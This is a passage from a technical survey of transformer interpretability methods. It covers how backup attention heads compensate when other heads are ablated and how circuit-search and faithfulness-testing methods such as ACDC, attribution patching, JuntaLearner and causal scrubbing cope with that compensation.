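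They also tested eight models from other families, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed four induction heads and then the ten other heads that scored highest under conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, with an average ratio of 6.7 across families. Choosing heads by a gradient-based score calculated on the intact model did about as well, with a ratio of 6.9. Choosing the heads that did the most damage when removed alone did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models.

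This test doesn't show that the chosen heads were backups. Gong and colleagues themselves reject damage as a criterion in the IOI experiments, because removing unrelated but important heads can do more harm than removing the backups. So the evidence that the method specifically identifies backups comes mainly from GPT-2 small.

The analyst also has to supply S, and Gong and colleagues treat finding it as a separate problem. Ablating heads one at a time may not identify S, because repair also hides the name movers' importance, but measuring heads' direct contributions would help in this circuit. S needn't be complete, since one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

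### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Interactions can also describe how several inputs combine at one component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of gate by how a receiving component depends on its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. In the hypothetical case below, removing both inputs always causes a drop of 3.

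| Gate | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| ADDER | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

The Shapley values are identical although the consequences of removing one input range from none to total failure. The interaction distinguishes all three gates.

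Chen and colleagues classify connections in a real model without testing every combination. They search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Noising can miss the inputs to an OR gate, and denoising can miss the inputs to an AND gate. They therefore label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

Chen and colleagues tested the AND, OR and ADDER labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one, while for ADDER gates, removing two did much more. Removing one connection into an OR gate did little damage, but this is weak evidence for the label because the noising search had already left those connections out. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the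 noising circuit is much larger than the other, some of its extra ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues give both circuits similar numbers of connections.

The gates match the known roles of the heads well. Inputs to the same OR gate almost always have the same role, which suggests that they are substitutes, while inputs to an AND gate usually have different roles.

Real groups of heads needn't match any gate exactly. Removing the name movers alone does 0.28 damage, removing their backups alone does 0.30, and removing both does 1.30, which puts them between an ADDER and an OR gate. Freezing each input of an OR gate in turn while removing the other can show whether both inputs are active or one is a silent backup, which the damages alone can't show.

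### Heads whose role varies between runs

If two heads can substitute for each other, either can look essential once the other is removed. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this throughout four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They kept each model's weights fixed, multiplied every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjusted all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task.

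A gate near 1 may mean that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore continued the fitting twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0.

| Role | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

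They repeated this with ten random seeds for each model and task. Across the tasks, 84 percent of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few did so in every run. On syntax problems, 68 to 73 percent of heads were facilitating in at least one run, depending on the model, and at most 1.5 percent were facilitating in every run. Results were more stable on mathematics problems, where 18 to 38 percent of heads were facilitating in every run.

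Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task. Suppose heads A and B are the inputs to an OR gate. Under pressure towards 0, one run may close A and keep B, while another does the reverse. Each head then looks facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the other. A single run can therefore find a sufficient circuit without showing that the heads outside it are useless.

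Redundancy doesn't fully explain the variation, because more than half of the heads were also interfering in at least one run on syntax. Nam and colleagues suggest that a head may help alongside some heads and harm alongside others, but the fitting may also reach different solutions for reasons unrelated to the model's ordinary computation. They confirmed the roles by switching heads on and off while leaving the other gates at their fitted values. This supports each role under those gate values but not in the intact model.

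### Synergy and redundancy

The interaction between two heads can also depend on which other heads are present. Two heads are redundant if they can replace each other, as in an OR gate, and synergistic if they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, as in an AND gate. When interactions are measured as damage, redundancy is positive and synergy is negative. If a pair is redundant in some contexts and equally synergistic in others, its average interaction is zero, the same as for two independent heads.

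Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed number is the wrong way to describe an interaction. Their main example has three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any input with a random value makes the output wrong half the time, so the average squared error is 1/2 unless all three inputs are kept.

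Keeping inputs 1 and 2 together adds no benefit beyond those of keeping each alone if input 3 is random, but it adds 1/2 if input 3 is kept. Some standard measures use only the first case and assign the pair 0, while others average the two cases and assign it 1/4. Neither value shows that the effect requires all three inputs.

The example is exact, but Aghilar and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove that every such number fails in every system. The result also depends on starting with all inputs removed. If we start from the intact system, removing one input causes a loss of 1/2, and so does removing both. The pair therefore has an interaction of −1/2, which correctly shows that the two inputs need each other.

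One paper's alternative is to calculate the interaction in every context and report the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy separately. The paper applies this method to ten heads of the IOI circuit by testing all 1,024 combinations under mean ablation.

| Pair of heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
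| Induction head and S-inhibition head | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token head and induction head | 0 | 0.226 |

The last two rows fit the known circuit, in which duplicate-token and induction heads write similar signals and the S-inhibition heads pass them on. Two numbers may be useful because the name movers have substantial synergy in some contexts and redundancy in others.

Aghilar and colleagues also describe heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. Their ten heads include none of the eight backup name movers, so the experiment doesn't measure the best-known redundancy in the circuit. They also take the strongest value over 256 contexts for each pair, which favours extreme results, including those from contexts where most of the ten heads are missing and the model is far from its ordinary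 state.

### Dividing credit by Shapley value

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the damage that meets four reasonable conditions, which is the best argument for using it. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the damage gets nothing, and when two measures of damage are added, each component's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures. Single-head ablation fails the first condition whenever components interact, and it can give two redundant heads no credit. The Shapley value gives credit to a backup component if removing it does damage in some context and never helps in another.

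Shapley values partly reflect situations that don't arise in ordinary use. If we treat the IOI name movers and backups as two components, their Shapley values are 0.64 and 0.66. The name movers write most of the answer in the intact model, but the backups get slightly more credit because the Shapley value gives equal weight to a group's effect when the other group is present and its effect when the other group is removed. This weighting is reasonable for measuring reliance across possible failures, but misleading as an account of how the model produced its answer.

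A head's share also falls as the number of substitutes rises. If any one of twelve heads is enough to prevent a loss of 3, each has a Shapley value of 0.25. Responsibility, which depends on how many other components must change before a given one makes a difference, falls in the same way. An engineer who deleted every head with a Shapley value below 0.3 would delete all twelve and incur the full loss of 3.

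*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses an approximate Shapley score to choose which heads to delete from GPT-2. The approximation considers only single heads and pairs, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of heads. On mathematics problems, deleting the lowest-scoring 20 percent of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random deletion raised it to about 38. When less than about 12 percent of heads were deleted, random deletion sometimes worked better than the score.

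This is little evidence for using Shapley values to divide up ablation damage, because Bouchaffra's score doesn't use ablation damage. It measures how varied a head's attention is and how much information pairs of heads share about which token they attend to most. It also adds the shared information to each head's score, whereas the general formula in the same paper would subtract it, so heads that duplicate each other score higher instead of lower.

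Even an exact Shapley value wouldn't predict the effect of deleting a particular set, because it averages over the removal of many other sets. Predicting that effect requires D for that set, which a single joint ablation measures.

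## Searching for circuits when components compensate

A joint ablation measures the damage from removing a chosen set of components. GPT-2 small has too many possible sets of heads to try them all, so researchers use search algorithms to choose one. Older algorithms test or estimate the effect of one component or connection at a time, and compensation causes different errors in each. Newer ones adjust a whole set at once.

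### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph of the model and removes connections one by one, working backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming connections in turn. It replaces the value that a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, then measures the KL divergence between the predictions of the remaining graph and those of the intact model. The removal becomes permanent if

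KL(without the connection) − KL(with the connection) < τ

where the researcher chooses the threshold τ. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail. In one test, the model completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections for this task, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Now suppose heads A and B both feed neuron C, which gives its full output if it receives either one. Losing both raises the KL divergence by 3, and τ is 0.1.

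| Order of testing | Head tested first | Head tested second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Removing A costs 0, so A goes | Removing B now costs 3, so B stays | B → C |
| B, then A | Removing B costs 0, so B goes | Removing A now costs 3, so A stays | A → C |

Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, but neither shows that the model had a backup component. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, so among fully interchangeable heads, the earliest is kept regardless of what it does. They report that the order changed their results in one case, on an induction task.

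A silent backup causes less trouble, because ACDC cuts connections rather than whole heads. When it cuts the connection from a name mover to the output, the name mover's connection to the backup remains. The backup's input is unchanged, so it stays inactive and the output shows the full effect of the cut. Cutting the backup's own connection to the output then has no effect, so ACDC removes that connection, and the backup can't compensate for anything removed later. The resulting circuit includes the active head but not its backup.

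Small losses can still accumulate, because each test compares the graph only with the one just before it. With a threshold of 0.01, two hundred removals that each raise the KL divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 1.8 in total, though none would fail the test.

ACDC has more difficulty with heads that lower the correct answer's logit. When Conmy and colleagues scored IOI circuits by logit difference, the search did not recover the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. ACDC also separated the documented IOI connections from the rest less well with logit difference (AUC 0.589) than with KL divergence (AUC 0.869).

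Searching for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference, instead of one that maximises it, doesn't solve the problem. In one run of an early version, the logit difference of the remaining graph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, falling both above and below the target of about 3.55. When the difference is above the target, removing a helpful head brings it closer, so the search discards a head it would have kept if the difference were below the target. This makes the result depend even more on the order of removal.

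### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model for every connection it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each position separately. Attribution patching, a method that Neel Nanda proposed, avoids patching them individually. It estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

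estimate = (Z(x′) − Z(x)) · ∂Y/∂Z

Here Z(x) is the component's output on the original prompt and Z(x′) is its output on the altered one. The gradient ∂Y/∂Z, taken on the original prompt, is how much the model's output Y changes per small change in Z. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

The gradient includes the component's direct route to the output and the routes through later components. If later components compensate, the direct and indirect terms have opposite signs. Suppose that patching a head directly lowers the logit by 1.00 and later components restore 0.90. If the gradient gets the direct term right but overestimates the restoration by 10 percent, because later components don't respond in exact proportion, it gives a net drop of 0.01 instead of 0.10.

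| | Direct term | Response of later components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | −1.00 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Gradient estimate | −1.00 | +0.99 | −0.01 |

A 10 percent error in one term has made the total ten times too small. Compensation therefore lowers the head's score twice, first by reducing the true total effect from 1.00 to 0.10, and then by magnifying the relative error in the estimate, because the terms nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues count only the second reduction as an error, because they judge attribution patching by how well it matches exact patching. They acknowledge that exact patching also gives a low score to a head when other components compensate for it, and note that direct effects take little compute to calculate.

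One of the two changes in the improved method, AtP\*, deals with saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change to its query hardly alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would shift the head's attention to another position. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows.

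The other change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It computes the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer at its original value, so the layer acts as a witness. GradDrop then combines the sizes of the estimates:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

In the example above, suppose the model has four layers, the head is in layer 1 and the whole response comes from layer 3.

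| Layer blocked | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.01 |

The formula divides by three instead of four because blocking layer 1 also blocks the head itself. The score is 0.34, which is large enough to make the head a candidate worth checking, although it measures neither the head's direct effect nor its total effect. GradDrop works less well when many layers share the response. If nine layers each restored 0.11, blocking any one of them would leave an estimate of only −0.12.

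Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for the country of a given city. GradDrop corrected the estimates for three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as cancellation predicts; the median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

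GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because terms that nearly cancel on one prompt often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts.

They also recommend patching the top candidates exactly, one at a time, to remove any whose effects the gradient overestimated. This check can reverse GradDrop's changes to the ranking because an exact patch lets later components respond. If those components do compensate for a head that GradDrop promoted for its large direct effect, the head drops back down the list.

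### Integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same gradient estimate to connections. Hanna and colleagues refined it in 2024 as EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. Instead of taking one gradient on the original prompt, it averages gradients over a series of blends between the two prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the general calculation, which in the notation above is

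estimate = (Z(x′) − Z(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂Y/∂Z at xᵢ, where xᵢ = (i/m) x + (1 − i/m) x′

and i runs from 1 to m. The method blends the prompts as vectors, since there is no word halfway between "Mary" and "Alice".

This helps with interchangeable heads that are active together. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and C outputs A + B up to a maximum of 1. On the original prompt, A + B is 2, so C is at its maximum and the gradient for each head is zero. Patching either head alone also leaves C unchanged. But as the blend moves towards the altered prompt, A + B falls evenly from 2 to 0. Over the second half of the path, A + B is below 1 and the gradient for each head is 1. The average gradient over the whole path is therefore 0.5, which gives each head an estimate of −0.5. The two estimates add up to the true joint effect of −1.

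In a test by Gong and colleagues, EAP-IG identified backup heads poorly, even though its blended prompts weaken the heads that backups replace. It separated the eight documented backups in the IOI circuit from other heads with an AUC of only 0.581, below plain attribution patching at 0.650 and GradDrop at 0.665. Blending the prompts may weaken the information that the backups need as well as the name movers' signal, in which case the backups would never take over.

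Gradients can find backups if researchers compute them while the backups are working, so the gradient approximation itself isn't the main obstacle. Gong and colleagues also calculated the GradDrop score twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked heads by the difference. The AUC rose to 0.938, almost equal to that of conditional co-ablation, which makes the same comparison with exact ablations.

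### Learning which components to keep

Scoring components separately and then keeping the highest scorers can produce a poor set, because their effects don't simply add up. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for the set directly. It is a form of mask learning and fits gates much as causal head gating does, but each gate belongs to a connection and mixes its original value with its value on the altered prompt. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

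loss on the task + λ × (number of open gates)

If A and B are interchangeable, keeping both adds an extra penalty of λ with no benefit, so the best solution keeps only one. The formula doesn't determine which one, just as the heads' functions don't determine which one ACDC keeps.

The researcher must choose λ, and each value gives a circuit of a different size. Arora and colleagues ran a version that masks whole components instead of connections. Covering the range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation as their own method, and the results were still worse. The circuits were almost nested, with each smaller one contained in the larger ones, and a single ranking can represent a nested family.

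Matryoshka Attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls, learns that ranking. Every component has a score s, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. It draws a budget k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. It converts the scores into gates, σ(s + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c is whatever constant makes the gates add up to k.
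3. It runs the model with each component's output mixed according to its gate, and adjusts the scores to improve the answer.

Four components with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would get these gates:

| Budget | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Each gate opens further as the budget grows, and the order of the gates never changes. The budget replaces λ, so one training run covers every circuit size. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores after one step of simple gradient descent are, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores depend on which other components are already in the set.

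A component with a closed gate stays at its value from the altered prompt, so it can't respond to changes elsewhere, and components outside the circuit can't self-repair during this test. The result is therefore good evidence of which components are enough to produce the behaviour. However, a backup is unlikely to rank highly, because the head it backs up is usually in the set already. If an experimenter later removes the learned circuit from the intact model, the backups can compensate for the loss.

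Arora and colleagues train the scores to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out heads that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Their method leads the MIB benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that exactly matched the intact model at every size would score about 1, so the learned circuits must often favour the right answer far more strongly than the intact model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same on the benchmark's public test data, where most of the method's lead came from exceeding the intact model. These circuits may be good at producing the answer but omit opposing heads that are part of how the model works.

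### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patch the set itself while the rest of the model keeps running. Their score, the witness-integrated set effect, is the average noising effect over many sets of heads, each with its own randomly chosen witnesses. Sampling these sets uniformly is slow, so their algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth sampling.

JuntaLearner gives every head an inclusion score that starts at zero. At each step, it draws several sets of heads, each time adding random noise to the scores and taking the k heads with the highest totals. For each set, it can also pick a fraction of the later heads outside the set as witnesses and hold them at their values from the original prompt. It then patches the heads in the set, measures how far the right answer's lead falls, and raises the scores of heads that contributed to a larger fall. Each head is either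 fully in or fully out of the set when the model runs, but the gradient calculation treats membership as a matter of degree.

The set size k starts large and shrinks. The standard sequence is 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. Large sets are more likely to contain both a head and its substitute. In GPT-2 small, a random set of 20 heads contains a given pair about 1.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0.01 percent for a random set of 2. Smaller sets then show which heads in a damaging set were responsible. The search moves to the next size early if the leading heads have stopped changing.

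JuntaLearner ranks heads by the sum of the gradients it recorded during training, rather than by their final inclusion scores. The optimiser divides each head's updates by the recent size of that head's gradients, so a head with a small but steady effect can end up with the same inclusion score as one with a large effect. JuntaLearner rescales each step to a similar overall size and caps each head's contribution at three times its typical value, so that one lucky draw can't determine the ranking.

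When the sequence ends with single heads, the algorithm can also measure the effect of each leading head individually and order the heads by effect. This would bring back the original problem for two interchangeable heads, since patching either one alone has no effect. In practice, the extra stage made little difference to the scores.

#### Results on five tasks and three models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and tracking objects in boxes, using GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below measure the damage from patching the circuit, the performance left when every other head is patched, and the damage to the task minus the average damage to other tasks. They average over the 15 task-model combinations, give extra weight to small circuits, and have a maximum of 1.

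| Method | Damage when patched | Performance on its own | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

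JuntaLearner clearly beat the gradient methods, but with one setting per model it was at most 0.01 ahead of exact patching, which ignores interactions. Its larger lead in the top row comes partly from selection, because the researchers tried 24 to 76 configurations for each combination and chose the best by the same scores the table reports. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner, exact patching and EAP were within a few hundredths of each other on almost every task. JuntaLearner's advantage was most consistent on Llama, where the single setting beat every other method on all three scores averaged over the tasks.

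Whether heads are ranked by signed or absolute effect matters more than the difference between JuntaLearner and exact patching. The exact-patching, EAP and EAP-IG rows use signed effects, so heads that oppose the answer come last. Ranking exact effects by absolute value puts heads that strongly oppose it near the top and lowers the three scores to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40.

Damage alone is a poor guide, as the results for EAP-IG on Qwen3 show. EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on damage for four of the five tasks. But on three tasks, patching the heads it chose harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the one under study, because it tended to choose the same heads for every task.

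#### Why witnesses add little

The standard settings for all three models hold no witnesses, so witnesses did not contribute to the results in the second row of the table. Holding every eligible head improved only specificity, and only on Qwen3, where settings with witnesses gave the most specific circuits on all five tasks.

Part of the reason is that sampling sets already prevents some of the compensation that witnesses are meant to block. If a set contains both a name mover and its backup, a witness has nothing left to block. The tests also let every unpatched head recompute, so they measure how much heads matter when others compensate, while a search that holds witnesses looks for heads that would matter if nothing compensated.

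The evidence for the shrinking sets is stronger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their training runs, and it predicted better results from shrinking sets than from sampling single heads throughout, on every score and for every model tested. But exact patching of single heads does nearly as well as the whole algorithm, so the gain may come partly from more efficient learning and not only from discovering interactions.

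### Choosing a method

Almost all these methods need pairs of prompts and a measure of the right answer. They differ in what else the researcher has to supply, how much compute they need and how they handle compensating components.

| Method | Cost | Further choices | Treatment of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One run per connection tested | Threshold, order of testing | Keeps one of several interchangeable heads, drops silent backups |
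| Attribution patching | Three passes for all components | None | Can miss both a head and its substitute |
| GradDrop | One extra backward pass per layer | None | Reveals a head whose effect one later layer cancels |
| EAP-IG | One backward pass per blended prompt | Number of blends | Can credit interchangeable heads that are active together |
| Edge pruning | One training run per circuit size | Size penalty | Tends to keep one of several interchangeable heads |
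| Matryoshka Attribution | One training run for all sizes | Learning rate | Finds a sufficient set, gives backups little credit |
| JuntaLearner | One training run for all sizes | Set sizes, share of witnesses | Can find heads that matter only when patched together |
| Conditional co-ablation | Two runs per candidate head | The heads to remove | Finds backups for those heads |

JuntaLearner's ranking doesn't separate a head that normally does the job from one that would replace it, because patching them together credits both. Conditional co-ablation separates them without altered prompts or the right answer, but only because the researcher first specifies the active heads. One of the other searches could identify those heads.

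The fastest method also depends on the size of the model. Exact patching needs a separate run for every head on every pair of prompts, while JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps and the number of sets and prompts in each step. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes and exact patching took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3, exact patching finished in seconds or minutes, and JuntaLearner took two to eight times as long.

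## Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

A search method returns a circuit even when it has missed much of the mechanism, so researchers need to test the circuit separately. Many later tests build on three criteria that Wang and colleagues published with the IOI circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit C. M is the whole model, K is a set of components from the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without them.

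- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, some K that leaves out v makes |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the intact model's. Completeness requires the two to keep behaving similarly when the same components are removed from both. Minimality requires each component in the circuit to affect its behaviour after at least one set of other components has been removed.

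Suppose head A writes 3.0 towards the right answer. Its backup, head B, writes nothing while A is working and 3.0 when A is missing. No other head contributes.

| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but removing A leaves the model at 3 and the circuit at 0, so the circuit's incompleteness is 3. Adding B makes the circuit complete. Removing B from the intact circuit changes nothing, but B still passes the minimality test because the definition lets the experimenter remove A first.

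The IOI circuit recovers 87 percent of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers differs from the model by only 0.1, so it is at least as good when judged by faithfulness alone.

A full test of completeness would need about 67 million choices of K, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built by a greedy search to make the score as bad as possible. The full circuit passed on the random sets and whole groups, while the smaller circuit failed. But the greedy search found sets on which the full circuit's incompleteness reached 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the full circuit is incomplete by their own definition. The smaller circuit did similarly badly under the greedy search. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could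 not explain them.

Gong and colleagues later measured how much of such a gap the backup heads fill. They took an IOI circuit that lacked these heads and added the ones that conditional co-ablation had recovered. This reduced incompleteness by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the smallest effect was about 1 percent of the original logit difference and Wang and colleagues could choose a favourable K for each head. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces this kind of judgement with statistical tests. It found that two published circuits could lose 20 percent of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

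### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. It doesn't test whether the model needs the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure both, using values from an altered prompt in place of means:

faithfulness = (Y_keep − Y_all) / (Y₀ − Y_all)

kill = (Y₀ − Y_cut) / (Y₀ − Y_all)

Y₀ is the intact model's average logit difference. Y_all is the average after patching every head under study, Y_keep after patching only the heads outside the circuit, and Y_cut after patching only the heads inside it. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone matches the intact model (Y_keep = Y₀), and kill is 1 if patching the circuit lowers the logit difference as much as patching every head (Y_cut = Y_all).

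Heads A and B show how far the two can diverge.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Kill |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |

Removing A does no damage because B takes over. B contributes nothing in the intact model, but it gets a perfect faithfulness score on its own because the test removes A, which causes B to take over. Conversely, if A and B both depended on an early head, removing that head would give a kill of 1, even though the head could not produce the answer by itself.

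The choice of measure affects which search method looks best. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two methods on 15 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution, which learns by patching everything outside a candidate circuit, had higher faithfulness in eight of them. JuntaLearner, which patches the circuit itself, had higher kill in 12 when it used one setting per model.

A high kill may only mean that the circuit contains parts that every task needs. To detect this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the same heads while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage:

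net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The negative value counts as zero, so that an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. The average damage to the other four tasks is 0.2, so net is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Net is useful when the goal is to disable one behaviour and leave the rest alone. It is less suitable for testing an explanation, because a model may use the same heads for several tasks. For example, the IOI circuit contains induction heads, so even a correct account of it should have a lower net when induction is one of the other tasks.

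### How the choice of test changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that an experimenter has to make before measuring faithfulness, including the type of ablation and the token positions it covers. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the percentage of the logit difference recovered was substantially higher. The median was well over 100 percent when they specified both connections and token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only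 for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave results below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

Smaller details also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean and was higher when the sentence named the subject first. The score also depended on when the researchers took the average, as two invented prompts show.

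| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | |

Wang and colleagues calculated their result by dividing the averages, which gives 89 percent. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gives 138 percent. The second method gives great weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name, because calculating their percentages involves dividing by a number close to zero.

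A circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others, so neither average shows how it does on a typical prompt. Miller and colleagues found an interquartile range across prompts of up to 50 percentage points, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the mean.

Even when a model's program is known, the choice between these procedures can change which connections count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers compiled from such programs. One of them computes the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". A connection from its input to an attention head carries only position information, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the model, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but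 resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

Earlier work tested search algorithms that used resampling but scored them against the circuit required under zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues scored all three algorithms against the circuit required under resampling and found that each recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as the set of prompts. For IOI, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation takes that decision as given.

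This makes scores from different studies hard to compare, but not every choice is arbitrary. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit at the level at which it was described, so a claim about connections should be tested by ablating connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, followed this advice and measured how much ignoring it changes the results. For sets of connections in five Pythia models, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the chosen connections and 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components.

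For the IOI circuit, the stricter test raised the score instead. The extra connections can carry signals that help or harm the answer, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram usually comes with an account of what each part does, and faithfulness doesn't test that account. The IOI circuit would be just as faithful if Wang and colleagues had given its heads the wrong roles. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation published in 2022, tests the account directly. It treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a claim about which activations an experimenter can replace without changing the behaviour. The test has four steps:

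1. State what information each component uses and passes on.
2. For each component, find other prompts that agree with the original on that information, however much they differ otherwise.
3. Replace the component's activation with its value on one of these prompts, drawn at random. If the hypothesis calls the component irrelevant, use any prompt.
4. Check whether the model still behaves as before.

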